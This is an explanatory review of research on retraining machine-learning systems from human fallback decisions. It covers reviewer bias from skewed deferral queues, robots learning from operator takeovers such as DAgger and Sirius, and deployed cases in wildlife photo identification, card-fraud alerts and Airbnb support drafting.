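The wildlife experiment, where a notice without a guess gave the best results, had only one question per photograph. The clinicians saw a blank next to other predictions, which is closer to an invoice form where the software has filled in the supplier and amount but left the category open. A system could hide all its predictions whenever it defers on any of them, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

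### When most deferred cases have the same answer

A confidence threshold also changes the mix of cases in the queue. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which about 3% belonged to the rarer class. When the systems deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. In a test on galaxy photographs, the researchers removed most training examples of one class, and under two of the methods that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90%.

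Their experiment tested whether such a skewed queue affects the people who work through it. The 226 online participants sorted 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without being told whether their answers were right. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the photographs for one group, 50% for another and 10% for the third. All the photographs came from the same two pools, so the groups differed only in the mix.

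Participants correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when nearly all galaxies were smooth, 72% when the classes were balanced, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. Non-smooth galaxies showed the same pattern, with the lowest accuracy where they were most common. Average accuracy across both classes was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the skewed groups. The mix had no significant overall effect in the statistical model, but its effect clearly depended on the class.

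Research on visual search would have predicted the opposite. For example, people searching luggage scans miss more dangerous objects when those objects are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved more like students in a multiple-choice exam who become suspicious after a long run of the same answer. In the skewed groups, people who switched to the other answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong than those who switched after a short one. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

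The effect on a training file could be serious. With 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones, an accuracy of 62% on the smooth galaxies produces about 51 false "non-smooth" labels. At most 15 "non-smooth" labels can be true, so at least 77% of them would be false. Much of this is due to the 9-to-1 ratio, since even the balanced group's accuracy would produce 38 false labels. At either accuracy, a model retrained on this file would learn about the rarer class in the queue mostly from wrong labels.

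The participants were not astronomers, the "true" classes came from a majority of earlier volunteers, and the researchers excluded low-quality photographs. Experienced reviewers might know what mix to expect, but a retrained model can change the mix every month, so their expectations may become wrong.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

People sometimes reject a machine's mistakes, even when disagreeing takes extra work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Some high-risk reports also get a "mandatory" label, which means staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

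A technical fault made some inputs to the score wrong, often because a database query returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and around 30% of the others. The social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the reports with too low a score for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem justified. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that had the mandatory label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Below the highest scores, however, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

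Staff had paid some attention to the tool. Among reports whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

The study used past records, without random assignment, and even the correct score is only a prediction. Staff could have made the same decisions without noticing that a score was wrong, because they had their own information from the call and the records. Such decisions may still be good enough as training labels, since a decision based on separate evidence can correct the model even if the person never notices its mistake.

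De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several conditions that may have helped the hotline staff. They could still open the original records, which contained the correct data, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a number. A summary of its inputs might have revealed the fault, or it might have discouraged staff from checking the originals. The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no records to consult and no experience of doing the job without suggestions. As a department's experienced clerks retire, its situation could gradually shift from that of the hotline to that of the crowdworkers.

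### How reviewers change over time

Reviewers in a fallback loop see mostly the model's worst outputs. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found that participants who corrected a program by redrawing the boxes it had placed around objects in pictures trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought the program was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

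In two further experiments, participants corrected the list of words that a program considered most relevant to a text's topic. This did not lower their trust, and they thought the program was improving, although it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to whether the task has an objectively right answer. In a fallback loop, falling trust could make reviewers less likely to copy the model's suggestions, but it could also lead them to change correct ones.

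Working mostly on hard cases doesn't necessarily discourage people. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment also stayed level over the 150 images, but a reviewer's job lasts much longer than that.

People can also pick up a model's bias without copying any particular answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first had 50 people judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

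Another 50 people then did the task with this network. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials in which the network disagreed, compared with 11% in a separate group whose partner was another person. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also shifted, from "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the network to 61% by the last block of trials. People who worked with human partners did not shift in this way.

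A second experiment used simpler algorithms and moving dots. When an algorithm overstated the share of dots moving to the right by about 25 points, the 120 participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. They also underestimated how much this algorithm had influenced them. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so working with a good model can improve people's independent judgement. The sessions were short, the pictures appeared for a second or less, and the researchers never retrained the network on the later answers. The experiments therefore cover only one pass through the feedback loop and don't show whether the drift would continue.

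The evidence on loss of skill is thinner. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found only one study that directly measured clinicians' performance without AI after they had worked with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5).

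The study is observational. The 19 doctors were experienced, but nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so a change in the patients, the season or another trend could explain the drop. The software also ran throughout every assisted procedure, alongside the doctor, whereas a fallback system handles routine cases without a reviewer. A fallback system could erode skill faster, because reviewers get no practice on ordinary cases, or more slowly, because they still decide the difficult ones unaided.

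### Hiding the suggestion

Hiding the model's guess has the best experimental support of the available remedies. It made labels more accurate in the wildlife experiment and greatly reduced agreement with GPT-4 in the conversation experiment. However, reviewers lose a useful hint on cases where the model is usually right.

Glickman and Sharot's procedure offers a compromise. A clerk could enter a category, then see the model's suggestion and confirm or change the entry. The department would book the invoice under the final answer but keep the first one as the training label. The suggestion on that invoice could not affect its label, but suggestions on earlier invoices still could, as the drift in participants' first answers shows. Every review would also take an extra step.

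A department can also measure its own copying rate by hiding the model's suggestion at random. Suppose it hides the suggestion on 200 of 2,000 deferred invoices. If clerks agree with the model on 70% of those and on 80% of the other 1,800, the suggestion changes about one answer in ten. This estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the department would need several months of data for a precise figure, but it would know within the first month if clerks were copying half of the suggestions.

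### Second labels

A second opinion has little value if both people saw the same suggestion. In the conversation experiment, five people reviewed every excerpt, yet their majority label moved strongly towards GPT-4's. Agreement among the five also rose, which a manager could easily mistake for better quality. Second reviewers therefore need to work without seeing the suggestion or the first reviewer's answer.

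Even independent reviewers add little accuracy on cases that nearly everyone finds hard. In the wildlife experiment, participants who had not seen the model's guess were right on 66% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. If five of them voted on each photograph, the majority would be right on 78% of the first group and 51% of the second, assuming that the photographs within each group are equally hard and the voters' errors are independent. Voting would therefore mostly improve labels where the model was already right.

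A second reviewer with better information, such as a clerk who phones the supplier, would help more. The other invoices in that person's queue may also matter. If two clerks work through the same skewed set of invoices, they may develop the same false expectations. Mixing in invoices from a random audit would make the queue more varied, give reviewers practice on routine cases, and provide labels from above the threshold. This is an inference from the galaxy and colonoscopy results, and none of these studies tried it.

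### Disagreement and "cannot tell"

When two reviewers disagree, most systems store a single answer. The first experiment by Glickman and Sharot suggests why this can be harmful. They trained their network on correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", and the network's answers shifted towards "more sad" by the same 3 points. Then they trained it on random labels with the same small bias, and it answered "more sad" every time. In the earlier example, a model labelled every healthcare worker a nurse for the same reason. Fallback labels for the hardest cases may also be close to random, so a slight bias among reviewers could lead the model to give the same answer in all of those cases.

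Storing both answers would at least let the operator find such cases and give them less weight in training. Recording reviewers' confidence would also be useful, because in the wildlife experiment a suggestion changed low-confidence answers more than twice as often as high-confidence ones.

The case for a "cannot tell" button is similar but rests on less evidence, because none of these experiments offered participants one. Suppose reviewers know the answer to 240 of 1,000 deferred cases and guess at random between two labels for the other 760. They would get about 620 right, close to the accuracy of the best condition in the wildlife experiment, and the file would contain about 380 false labels. With the button, it would contain 240 true labels and leave 760 cases unlabeled. Real reviewers can't separate what they know from what they are guessing this cleanly, and a busy reviewer might press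 the button to clear the queue.

The operator also has to decide what to do with the open cases. If the department deletes them, the model trains only on the deferred invoices that people found easy, and its scores on difficult invoices may rise because the training data lacks evidence against high scores. Keeping the open cases as examples of what to defer would avoid this, but somebody still has to decide where to book each invoice.

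## Robot trials that learn from human takeovers

Robot trials are the clearest tests of whether fallback labels improve a system. When a robot arm makes a mistake, a person takes control remotely and finishes the task, and the recorded movements become training data. Researchers can then let the retrained robot work alone and count how often it succeeds. Because they measure success at the task rather than agreement with the operator's labels, copied mistakes can't inflate the robot's score.

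### Why demonstrations alone fail

A robot's policy is the program that uses camera images and joint positions to choose the robot's next movement. The simplest way to train a policy is imitation, in which an expert performs the task many times and the policy learns to reproduce the expert's actions. But a small error can put the robot in a situation for which the expert's recordings contain no examples, making further errors more likely.

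*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters. Over a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows like T²ε in the worst case. For example, if a robot has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off track in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it always got back on track after 5 steps, the averages would be about 0.5 and 1.

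The accounts software doesn't have this problem, because misfiling one invoice doesn't change the next one.

### The DAgger algorithm

The solution that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect the expert's actions in the situations that the robot itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has five steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
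2. The robot attempts the task with the current policy. In early rounds, the expert can choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.
3. The expert gives the right action for every situation that came up, including those the robot reached by mistake.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
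5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies has a total cost of at most

the expert's cost + u × T × ε + a constant.

ε is the average error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small no matter how long the task is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if the robot knocks a part off the table and nobody can reach it, one error ruins all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as T and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. The proof also assumes unlimited recordings in each round and a strongly convex training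 objective, which neural networks generally don't have.

Step 3 is awkward in practice because the expert has to say what they would do at each moment while the robot does something else. Later methods let the person take control instead. This is more natural but produces labels only for the steps under human control, so feedback is selective again. The DAgger bound no longer applies directly, because it assumes a label for every situation.

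### Who starts the takeover

In a human-started takeover, the operator watches the robot and decides when to step in. This is an override, meaning that a person rejects or changes a decision the system made. It can correct errors the robot makes with high confidence, since the operator doesn't wait for the robot to report low confidence. However, it requires the operator's full attention.

In a robot-requested takeover, the software hands control to a person who may be doing other work. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method with two triggers for these requests, novelty and risk.

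The novelty score comes from several copies of the policy, each trained on a different random resample of the human data. The copies choose similar movements in familiar situations but tend to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The score is the variance of their outputs, averaged over the components of the movement.

Some tasks, such as threading a ring onto a peg, can be difficult even in a familiar situation. A second network therefore estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, giving less weight to success further in the future, and risk is 1 minus this estimate. The robot requests help when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The person then stays in control until the policy's choice of movement nearly matches theirs and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from switching back and forth.

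The operator chooses a budget for help requests, say 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the score that only 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. After 5,000 steps, that is roughly the 50th highest score. With this budget, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps in the main test and risk at 0.79%, or nearly 2% together.

Because the thresholds are relative, a robot in stable conditions continues to request help even after it improves, so it keeps collecting labels. The budget limits the number of requests but not the time they take. Successful training attempts averaged less than one takeover, yet the person controlled 42% of the steps.

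The main test was a simulated task in which an arm picks up a ring and puts it over a peg:

| Method | Human actions per successful training attempt | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| Human-started takeovers | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
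| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |

Both triggers seem to matter. ThriftyDAgger outperformed human-started takeovers, but it also collected about twice as many human actions per successful attempt, and the extra labels may explain part of its lead. On a real robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, human-started takeovers in 10, and imitation alone in none. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much.

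Having robots request help has a clearer advantage when one person supervises several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robot arms. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and decide when to step in. The participants also used fewer actions with ThriftyDAgger, and played a card-matching game between requests.

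### Learning during deployment

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that retrains a robot while it works under supervision. Liu and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook) and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). After the initial demonstrations, each robot went through three rounds of deployment and retraining. Each round lasted until human takeovers had supplied a third as many steps as the demonstrations, so a better robot had to work longer to produce the same number of labels.

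With the operator's help, the robot completed every task. Over the rounds, it succeeded more often without help, and the operator controlled a smaller share of the steps. Liu and colleagues report that the final success rate without help was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than with the best earlier methods. The evidence from the real tasks is limited, though, because they used one operator per task, one training run per method and 32 trials of each chosen policy.

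Sirius gives takeovers extra weight in training and ignores the moments just before them. The operator usually takes over because the robot has started to go wrong, but with a delay of about two seconds. The system therefore gives the last 15 robot actions before each takeover a weight of zero. It sets the other weights so that takeovers make up half of the effective training data and demonstrations keep their original share. Each weight is the desired share divided by the actual one. In a made-up dataset with 40 takeovers of 25 steps each, the weights would be:

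| Type of step | Steps | Actual share | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 600 | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 6,400 | 64% | 30% | 0.47 |

In the simulated tasks, the policy performed best when takeovers had a share of one half, and worse if any of the special weights was missing. Takeovers were also the most useful recordings to keep. When Liu and colleagues cut the stored data from more than 3,000 attempts to 500 by discarding those with the fewest takeovers, the policy performed at least as well.

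The last row of the table carries a risk because the policy learns to imitate any robot action that the operator lets pass, including mistakes the operator misses. An operator's inattention can affect the whole recording, whereas a clerk's inattention in the accounts department affects only the labels on deferred invoices.

Later systems need less human monitoring. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes the successor to Sirius, in which the robot requests help in later rounds only when the software predicts an anomaly. The predictor is trained on earlier takeovers. If it misses a type of failure, the robot doesn't request help, so there may be no takeover from which the predictor could learn to catch that failure.

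*ARMADA* (2025), which also detects failures automatically, compared its human workload with that of Sirius over three rounds. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. Part of ARMADA's larger drop comes from a higher starting share. It needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round because it rewinds the robot to an earlier point before the person takes over.

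### Looking for failures

As a robot improves, an operator who waits for it to fail in ordinary use spends more of their time watching it succeed. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions were equally likely, it failed in about half of the attempts from that quarter and in less than 1% of the others.

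Their method sets the starting positions for each round. The operator first repeats some of the attempts that failed in the latest test, then starts from positions as far as possible from any tried before. If a mistake is large, the operator also goes back to the start and demonstrates the whole task. For example, a takeover after the robot drops an object teaches it to pick the object up again, and the full demonstration teaches it to carry the object without dropping it.

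On three real tasks, combining this method with a network that learned from successes and failures to choose among the policy's proposed movements raised final success rates by 10 to 34 percentage points over ordinary human-started takeovers. People and robots together completed 98% of the training attempts. Each round also included a test, similar to a random audit, in which the robot usually made 50 attempts from new starting positions without human help.

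### When the takeover is a poor example

Giving takeovers a high weight assumes that the operator's actions are good. The robot company Physical Intelligence made the same assumption in a system that learns from both takeovers and the robot's own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π*0.6* that the training marks every human correction as a good action. But they also warn that taking over is disruptive, that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections, and that corrections don't improve finer points such as speed.

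*Q-OIL* (2026) supports the warning. Eight experienced remote robot operators supervised three simulated tasks. For every one of them, takeovers were less efficient than full demonstrations when measured against the shortest way of doing the task. An operator who takes over in the middle of a robot's mistake has to work from an awkward position.

One alternative is to learn from corrections without copying them exactly. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent corrections are in each direction. The robot has to stay close to the predicted correction in directions where people are consistent, but can experiment more freely in others. BEE's average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of new data.

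### A fleet of up to 96 robots

The largest of these trials, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), suggests that training on takeovers improves robots only up to a point. Two-armed robots arranged flowers, folded T-shirts, plugged in a phone charger, assembled a stool and packed a phone into its box. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average, and training on human-started takeovers raised this to 81.0%. Each policy attempted each task 120 times, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

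With a fixed collection time per robot, the gains from takeovers levelled off on two of the harder tasks as the fleet grew, and the success rate on the stool task eventually declined. The researchers suggest that the larger fleets may have had too few people monitoring them.

They then stopped collecting takeovers and let the robots learn from their own successful attempts. Operators only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end, searched for similar moments in successful attempts, and trained more often on the robot's actions in those moments.

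| Task | After takeovers | After learning from own successes |
|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Six people who did the same tasks by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time, almost exactly the average the robots reached after learning from takeovers. This fits the idea that a robot trained by imitation can't get much better than the people it imitates, and that further progress needs information about which attempts worked. But the match may be a coincidence, since the robots did worse than people at phone charging and slightly better at phone packaging.

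Training on successful attempts can make a policy worse. With 16 robots on the phone-packaging task, training on all successful attempts equally reduced the success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%, while the search for moments similar to failures raised it to 86.7%. Ankile and colleagues also found that adding the robot's own successes to the imitation data made their policy worse. Successful attempts contain many easy moments that the policy can already handle.

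### Homes, factories and company claims

Amin and colleagues tested their robots on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling packaging boxes for a factory. On some of the hardest tasks, their method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. They also report that one robot made espresso for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are the company's own measurements, and the robots learned from both takeovers and their own attempts, so the results don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

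The public evidence is weaker for robots on sale to households. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the Californian company 1X. Customers can schedule sessions in which an employee operates the robot remotely to do chores, and the company says that data from homes will help make NEO autonomous. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that 1X has received 10,000 preorders and that the first shipments are due later in 2026. The preorders and the plan don't measure how much the robots learn.

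The sessions also differ from the takeovers in the trials. If an employee does the whole chore, the recording is a demonstration that contains only the situations the employee gets into. To learn how to recover from its own mistakes, NEO would have to attempt the chore first.

### Failures that people can see

A robot operator usually sees whether a correction worked, whereas a clerk who books an invoice under the wrong category gets no sign of the mistake. If a plug is still outside its socket, the operator can try again, and the developer can leave failed attempts out of the imitation data, as Ankile and colleagues do.

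When results are visible, people can also label cases that nobody took over. In one day of training, the 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts, and the operators only had to mark each one as a success or a failure. Because every attempt has a recorded outcome, people find out about failures regardless of how confident the robot was. The accounts department could get the same information only by checking every invoice, which would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

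Trials also allow mistakes, because the operator can put the parts back in the same position and let the robot try again. A company can't repeat a payment to the wrong supplier just to see what the new model does.

Some robot failures are still hard to see. If a robot leaves a screw slightly loose, the stool may look finished, and the operator may mark the attempt as a success. The robot would then learn from a false label, and nobody would notice the mistake until the stool wobbled.

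## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Organisations that retrain deployed systems on people's decisions seldom have a result as easy to check as whether a robot has folded a shirt, and most of what they publish comes from their own staff. The records also cover several kinds of human review, because low confidence is only one reason a system sends a case to a person.

### Wildlife photographs from Mozambique

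The closest published match to a fallback loop is a system that identifies animals in photographs from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, trained a neural network on pictures from 60 motion-activated cameras. A person labels the photographs on which the network has low confidence. For the rest, the system accepts the network's answer and also stores it as a training label, called a pseudo-label. Retraining uses both kinds of label.

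The confidence score is an "energy" calculated from the network's raw outputs, rather than the usual softmax score. A softmax score only compares the known categories with each other, so an unfamiliar animal can score highly just because it looks more like a baboon than like any other known category.

In the main test, Miao and colleagues imitated two periods of data collection by splitting their photographs at random into two batches, one with 26 categories and one with 41. They trained the network on the first batch, ran it on the second, and retrained it. Then they ran the retrained network on 623,333 later, unlabelled photographs from the same sites.

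| Network and photographs | Sent to people | Accuracy of confident answers | Photographs of new categories sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, first batch | 20.5% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| First network, second batch | 21.3% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Retrained network, second batch | 27.8% | 90.2% | 82.6% |
| Retrained network, later photographs | 21.3% | 88.6% | 24 of 29 |

One expert needs an estimated 200 working days to label a million photographs. At that rate, labelling all the later photographs would take about 125 days, while labelling only the low-confidence ones would take about 27. But the share of photographs that needed human labels rose on the second batch, where the retrained network had more categories to tell apart, and returned to its level before retraining on the later photographs.

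The 90.1% and 82.6% in the last column are flattering because Miao and colleagues had first tuned the network on other photographs of the same "new" categories. The 75.7% comes from 15 categories the network had never encountered, so it is a better guide to how the network performs when a new species arrives.

The retrained network averaged 77.2% accuracy across the 41 categories. An ordinary network trained on human labels for the entire second batch averaged 75.8%, so the loop did slightly better with about a fifth of the labels. But only the retrained network used a training technique that helps with rare species, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result is due to the choice of photographs.

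### Confident answers as training labels

Pseudo-labels solve one problem with fallback labels, because the network trains on easy photographs as well as hard ones. But confident errors do more damage, because they enter the training data as correct answers, whereas in an ordinary fallback loop they only go uncorrected. In the second batch, 7.6% of the pseudo-labels were false, and these made up about 6% of all the labels.

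New species are the worst case, because the first network could only name categories it already knew. It gave confident answers for 24.3% of the photographs from the 15 new categories, all of them wrong. The training method revises pseudo-labels as the network improves, which may have corrected some of these errors, but nobody looks at the photographs. Among the later pictures, the network confidently misnamed the kind of sightings conservationists care most about: 4 of 24 African wild dogs, which the park was reintroducing, and 1 of 5 leopards, which had returned on their own.

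Overall accuracy can hide such errors. Baboons, warthogs and waterbuck make up more than 60% of the animal photographs in the original data, while only 22 show a pangolin. The network could get every pangolin wrong with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

The 88.6% in the table comes from a random audit in which two experts checked 1,000 of the network's confident answers. The network had accepted about 490,000 answers by itself, so roughly 56,000 of them were wrong, give or take about 10,000. At the labelling speed above, one expert can check 1,000 photographs in less than two hours. Miao and colleagues recommend repeating this check periodically so that errors don't spread through repeated training. This is worth doing because nearly four-fifths of the labels come from the network.

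Human labels were sometimes wrong. When experts reviewed some of the network's confident answers that contradicted the original labels, they found that most of the answers were right. In one photograph, the labellers had recorded a warthog but missed a vervet monkey that the network found. Labelling mistakes can't explain the 11.4% error rate in the audit, however, because experts judged those answers directly.

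In a later essay, *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence*, Miao and Liu (2022) argue that developers should aim to save human effort instead of maximising accuracy on a fixed test. They measure this saving as the share of confident answers, which also rises when a model becomes overconfident. They therefore also measure the accuracy of the confident answers and the share of new species sent to people. Both of these measures require correct labels for photographs above the confidence threshold.

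The earlier *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017) chose a threshold at which the network would match the 96.6% accuracy of human volunteers. It estimated that the network could then handle 99.3% of 3.2 million Serengeti photographs, saving over 17,000 hours of work. But the 96.6% is the volunteers' accuracy at naming species. The researchers had no expert labels for whether a photograph contained an animal at all, so they had to assume that the volunteers were equally accurate at judging that.

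### Card payments

In card-fraud detection, people label a tiny share of payments straight away, and the other labels arrive late. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine. A model scores each day's payments, and investigators phone cardholders to check whether the riskiest payments are fraudulent. The company labels any other payment as fraud if a customer reports it, and assumes it was genuine if enough days pass without a complaint.

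An alert differs slightly from a deferral because the model picks the payments with the highest risk rather than those with the lowest confidence. In practice the two groups overlap, because only about 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, and even among the hundred that look riskiest, 30 or more are usually genuine.

The researchers replayed 29 million stored payments by European cardholders through several models. They assumed that investigators could check 100 payments a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. Each model chose its own alerts, so each also received its own early labels. The table gives the average number of frauds per 100 alerts:

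| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 61 | 60 |
| Late labels only | 54 | 55 |
| Both, in a single model | 56 | 56 |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 70 | 66 |

In the 2013 data, keeping the two kinds of label separate caught about 13 more frauds a day than pooling them, with the same number of phone calls.

### Why two models did better

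The main reason is that late labels far outnumber the investigators' labels and so outweigh them. The single model trained on about 700 labels from investigators and 2.6 million late ones. The effect is clearer in a second pair of designs, which both averaged the scores of 17 models, 16 trained on late labels and one on the investigators' labels. Increasing the weight of the investigators' model from a seventeenth of the average to half raised the number of frauds per 100 alerts in the 2013 data from about 56 to 68.

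Because fraud is rare, each of the pooled model's 100 decision trees was trained on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of the genuine payments. With the 2013 figures, that sample would include, on average, less than one of the roughly 300 false alarms that investigators had found that week. Those false alarms are probably the most useful labels for making alerts more precise, since they show which suspicious-looking payments are harmless. The separate model was trained on them without this sampling.

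The age of the labels also matters, because late labels are at least a week old and fraudsters keep changing their methods. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a longer paper on the same problem, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) spliced together data from months far apart to create sudden changes. The two-model system's precision fell by 7.7% after the change, compared with 12.5% for a model trained only on late labels.

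That paper, which covers more than 75 million payments, also found that a model trained only on the investigators' labels was good at choosing the top hundred payments but by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk. It had learned almost nothing about ordinary purchases. An operator who replaced the late labels with the investigators' faster ones would therefore get a model that works only on cases like those it has already flagged.

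### Payments that nobody checks

Weighting did not correct the skew in the investigators' labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues weighted each label less the more likely its payment was to be reviewed, and the alerts became less precise. A payment that looks very suspicious is almost certain to be reviewed, so the weights reduced the influence of the payments that the model had to rank correctly. Weighting did work when the researchers instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500, regardless of how suspicious they looked.

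They also considered asking investigators to check some payments only to obtain labels, but rejected the idea as impractical. They argued that investigators would ignore such requests, and that each one would displace a check on a suspicious payment. Random checks would also find far less fraud. A hundred random phone calls a day would uncover about one fraud every five days, while the two-model system found up to 70 a day. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless treats choosing which payments to check as a form of active learning, and still pairs a model trained on early labels with one trained on late labels.

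Customers' reports partly replace a random audit at no extra cost, because they cover payments that the model classified as safe. They miss the frauds that customers never notice. The company labels these payments as genuine after a few days, so the model's confident errors become false labels. The replays couldn't detect these errors because they were scored against the same labels.

A replay also differs from live use because the stored data includes later frauds on the same card, whereas investigators in a working system block the card as soon as they confirm a fraud. The researchers therefore had to hide the card number from the models, which could otherwise have scored well just by recognising the card.

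### Customer support at Airbnb

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that drafts replies for customer-support staff at the rental company Airbnb. The model searches about ten thousand documents for relevant policies and proposes two replies. While working on the case, the staff member records which reply is better, whether they used it and why, which of the documents were relevant, and what information was missing. Staff do this whatever the system's confidence, so the data also cover cases that the model handles well.

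In the trial, 40 employees serving customers in the United States labelled more than 5,000 cases. The company then retrained the models that search, rank documents and write replies. It compared them with the existing models and with models retrained on offline labels, which people had made from stored conversations using spreadsheets and a labelling tool. All the tests used labels from the live system:

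| Measure | Existing models | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the first 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with documents cited by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels gave the best result on every measure, but offline labels had already produced between 41% and 70% of each improvement. More strikingly, an update takes weeks with live labels, compared with three months with offline ones.

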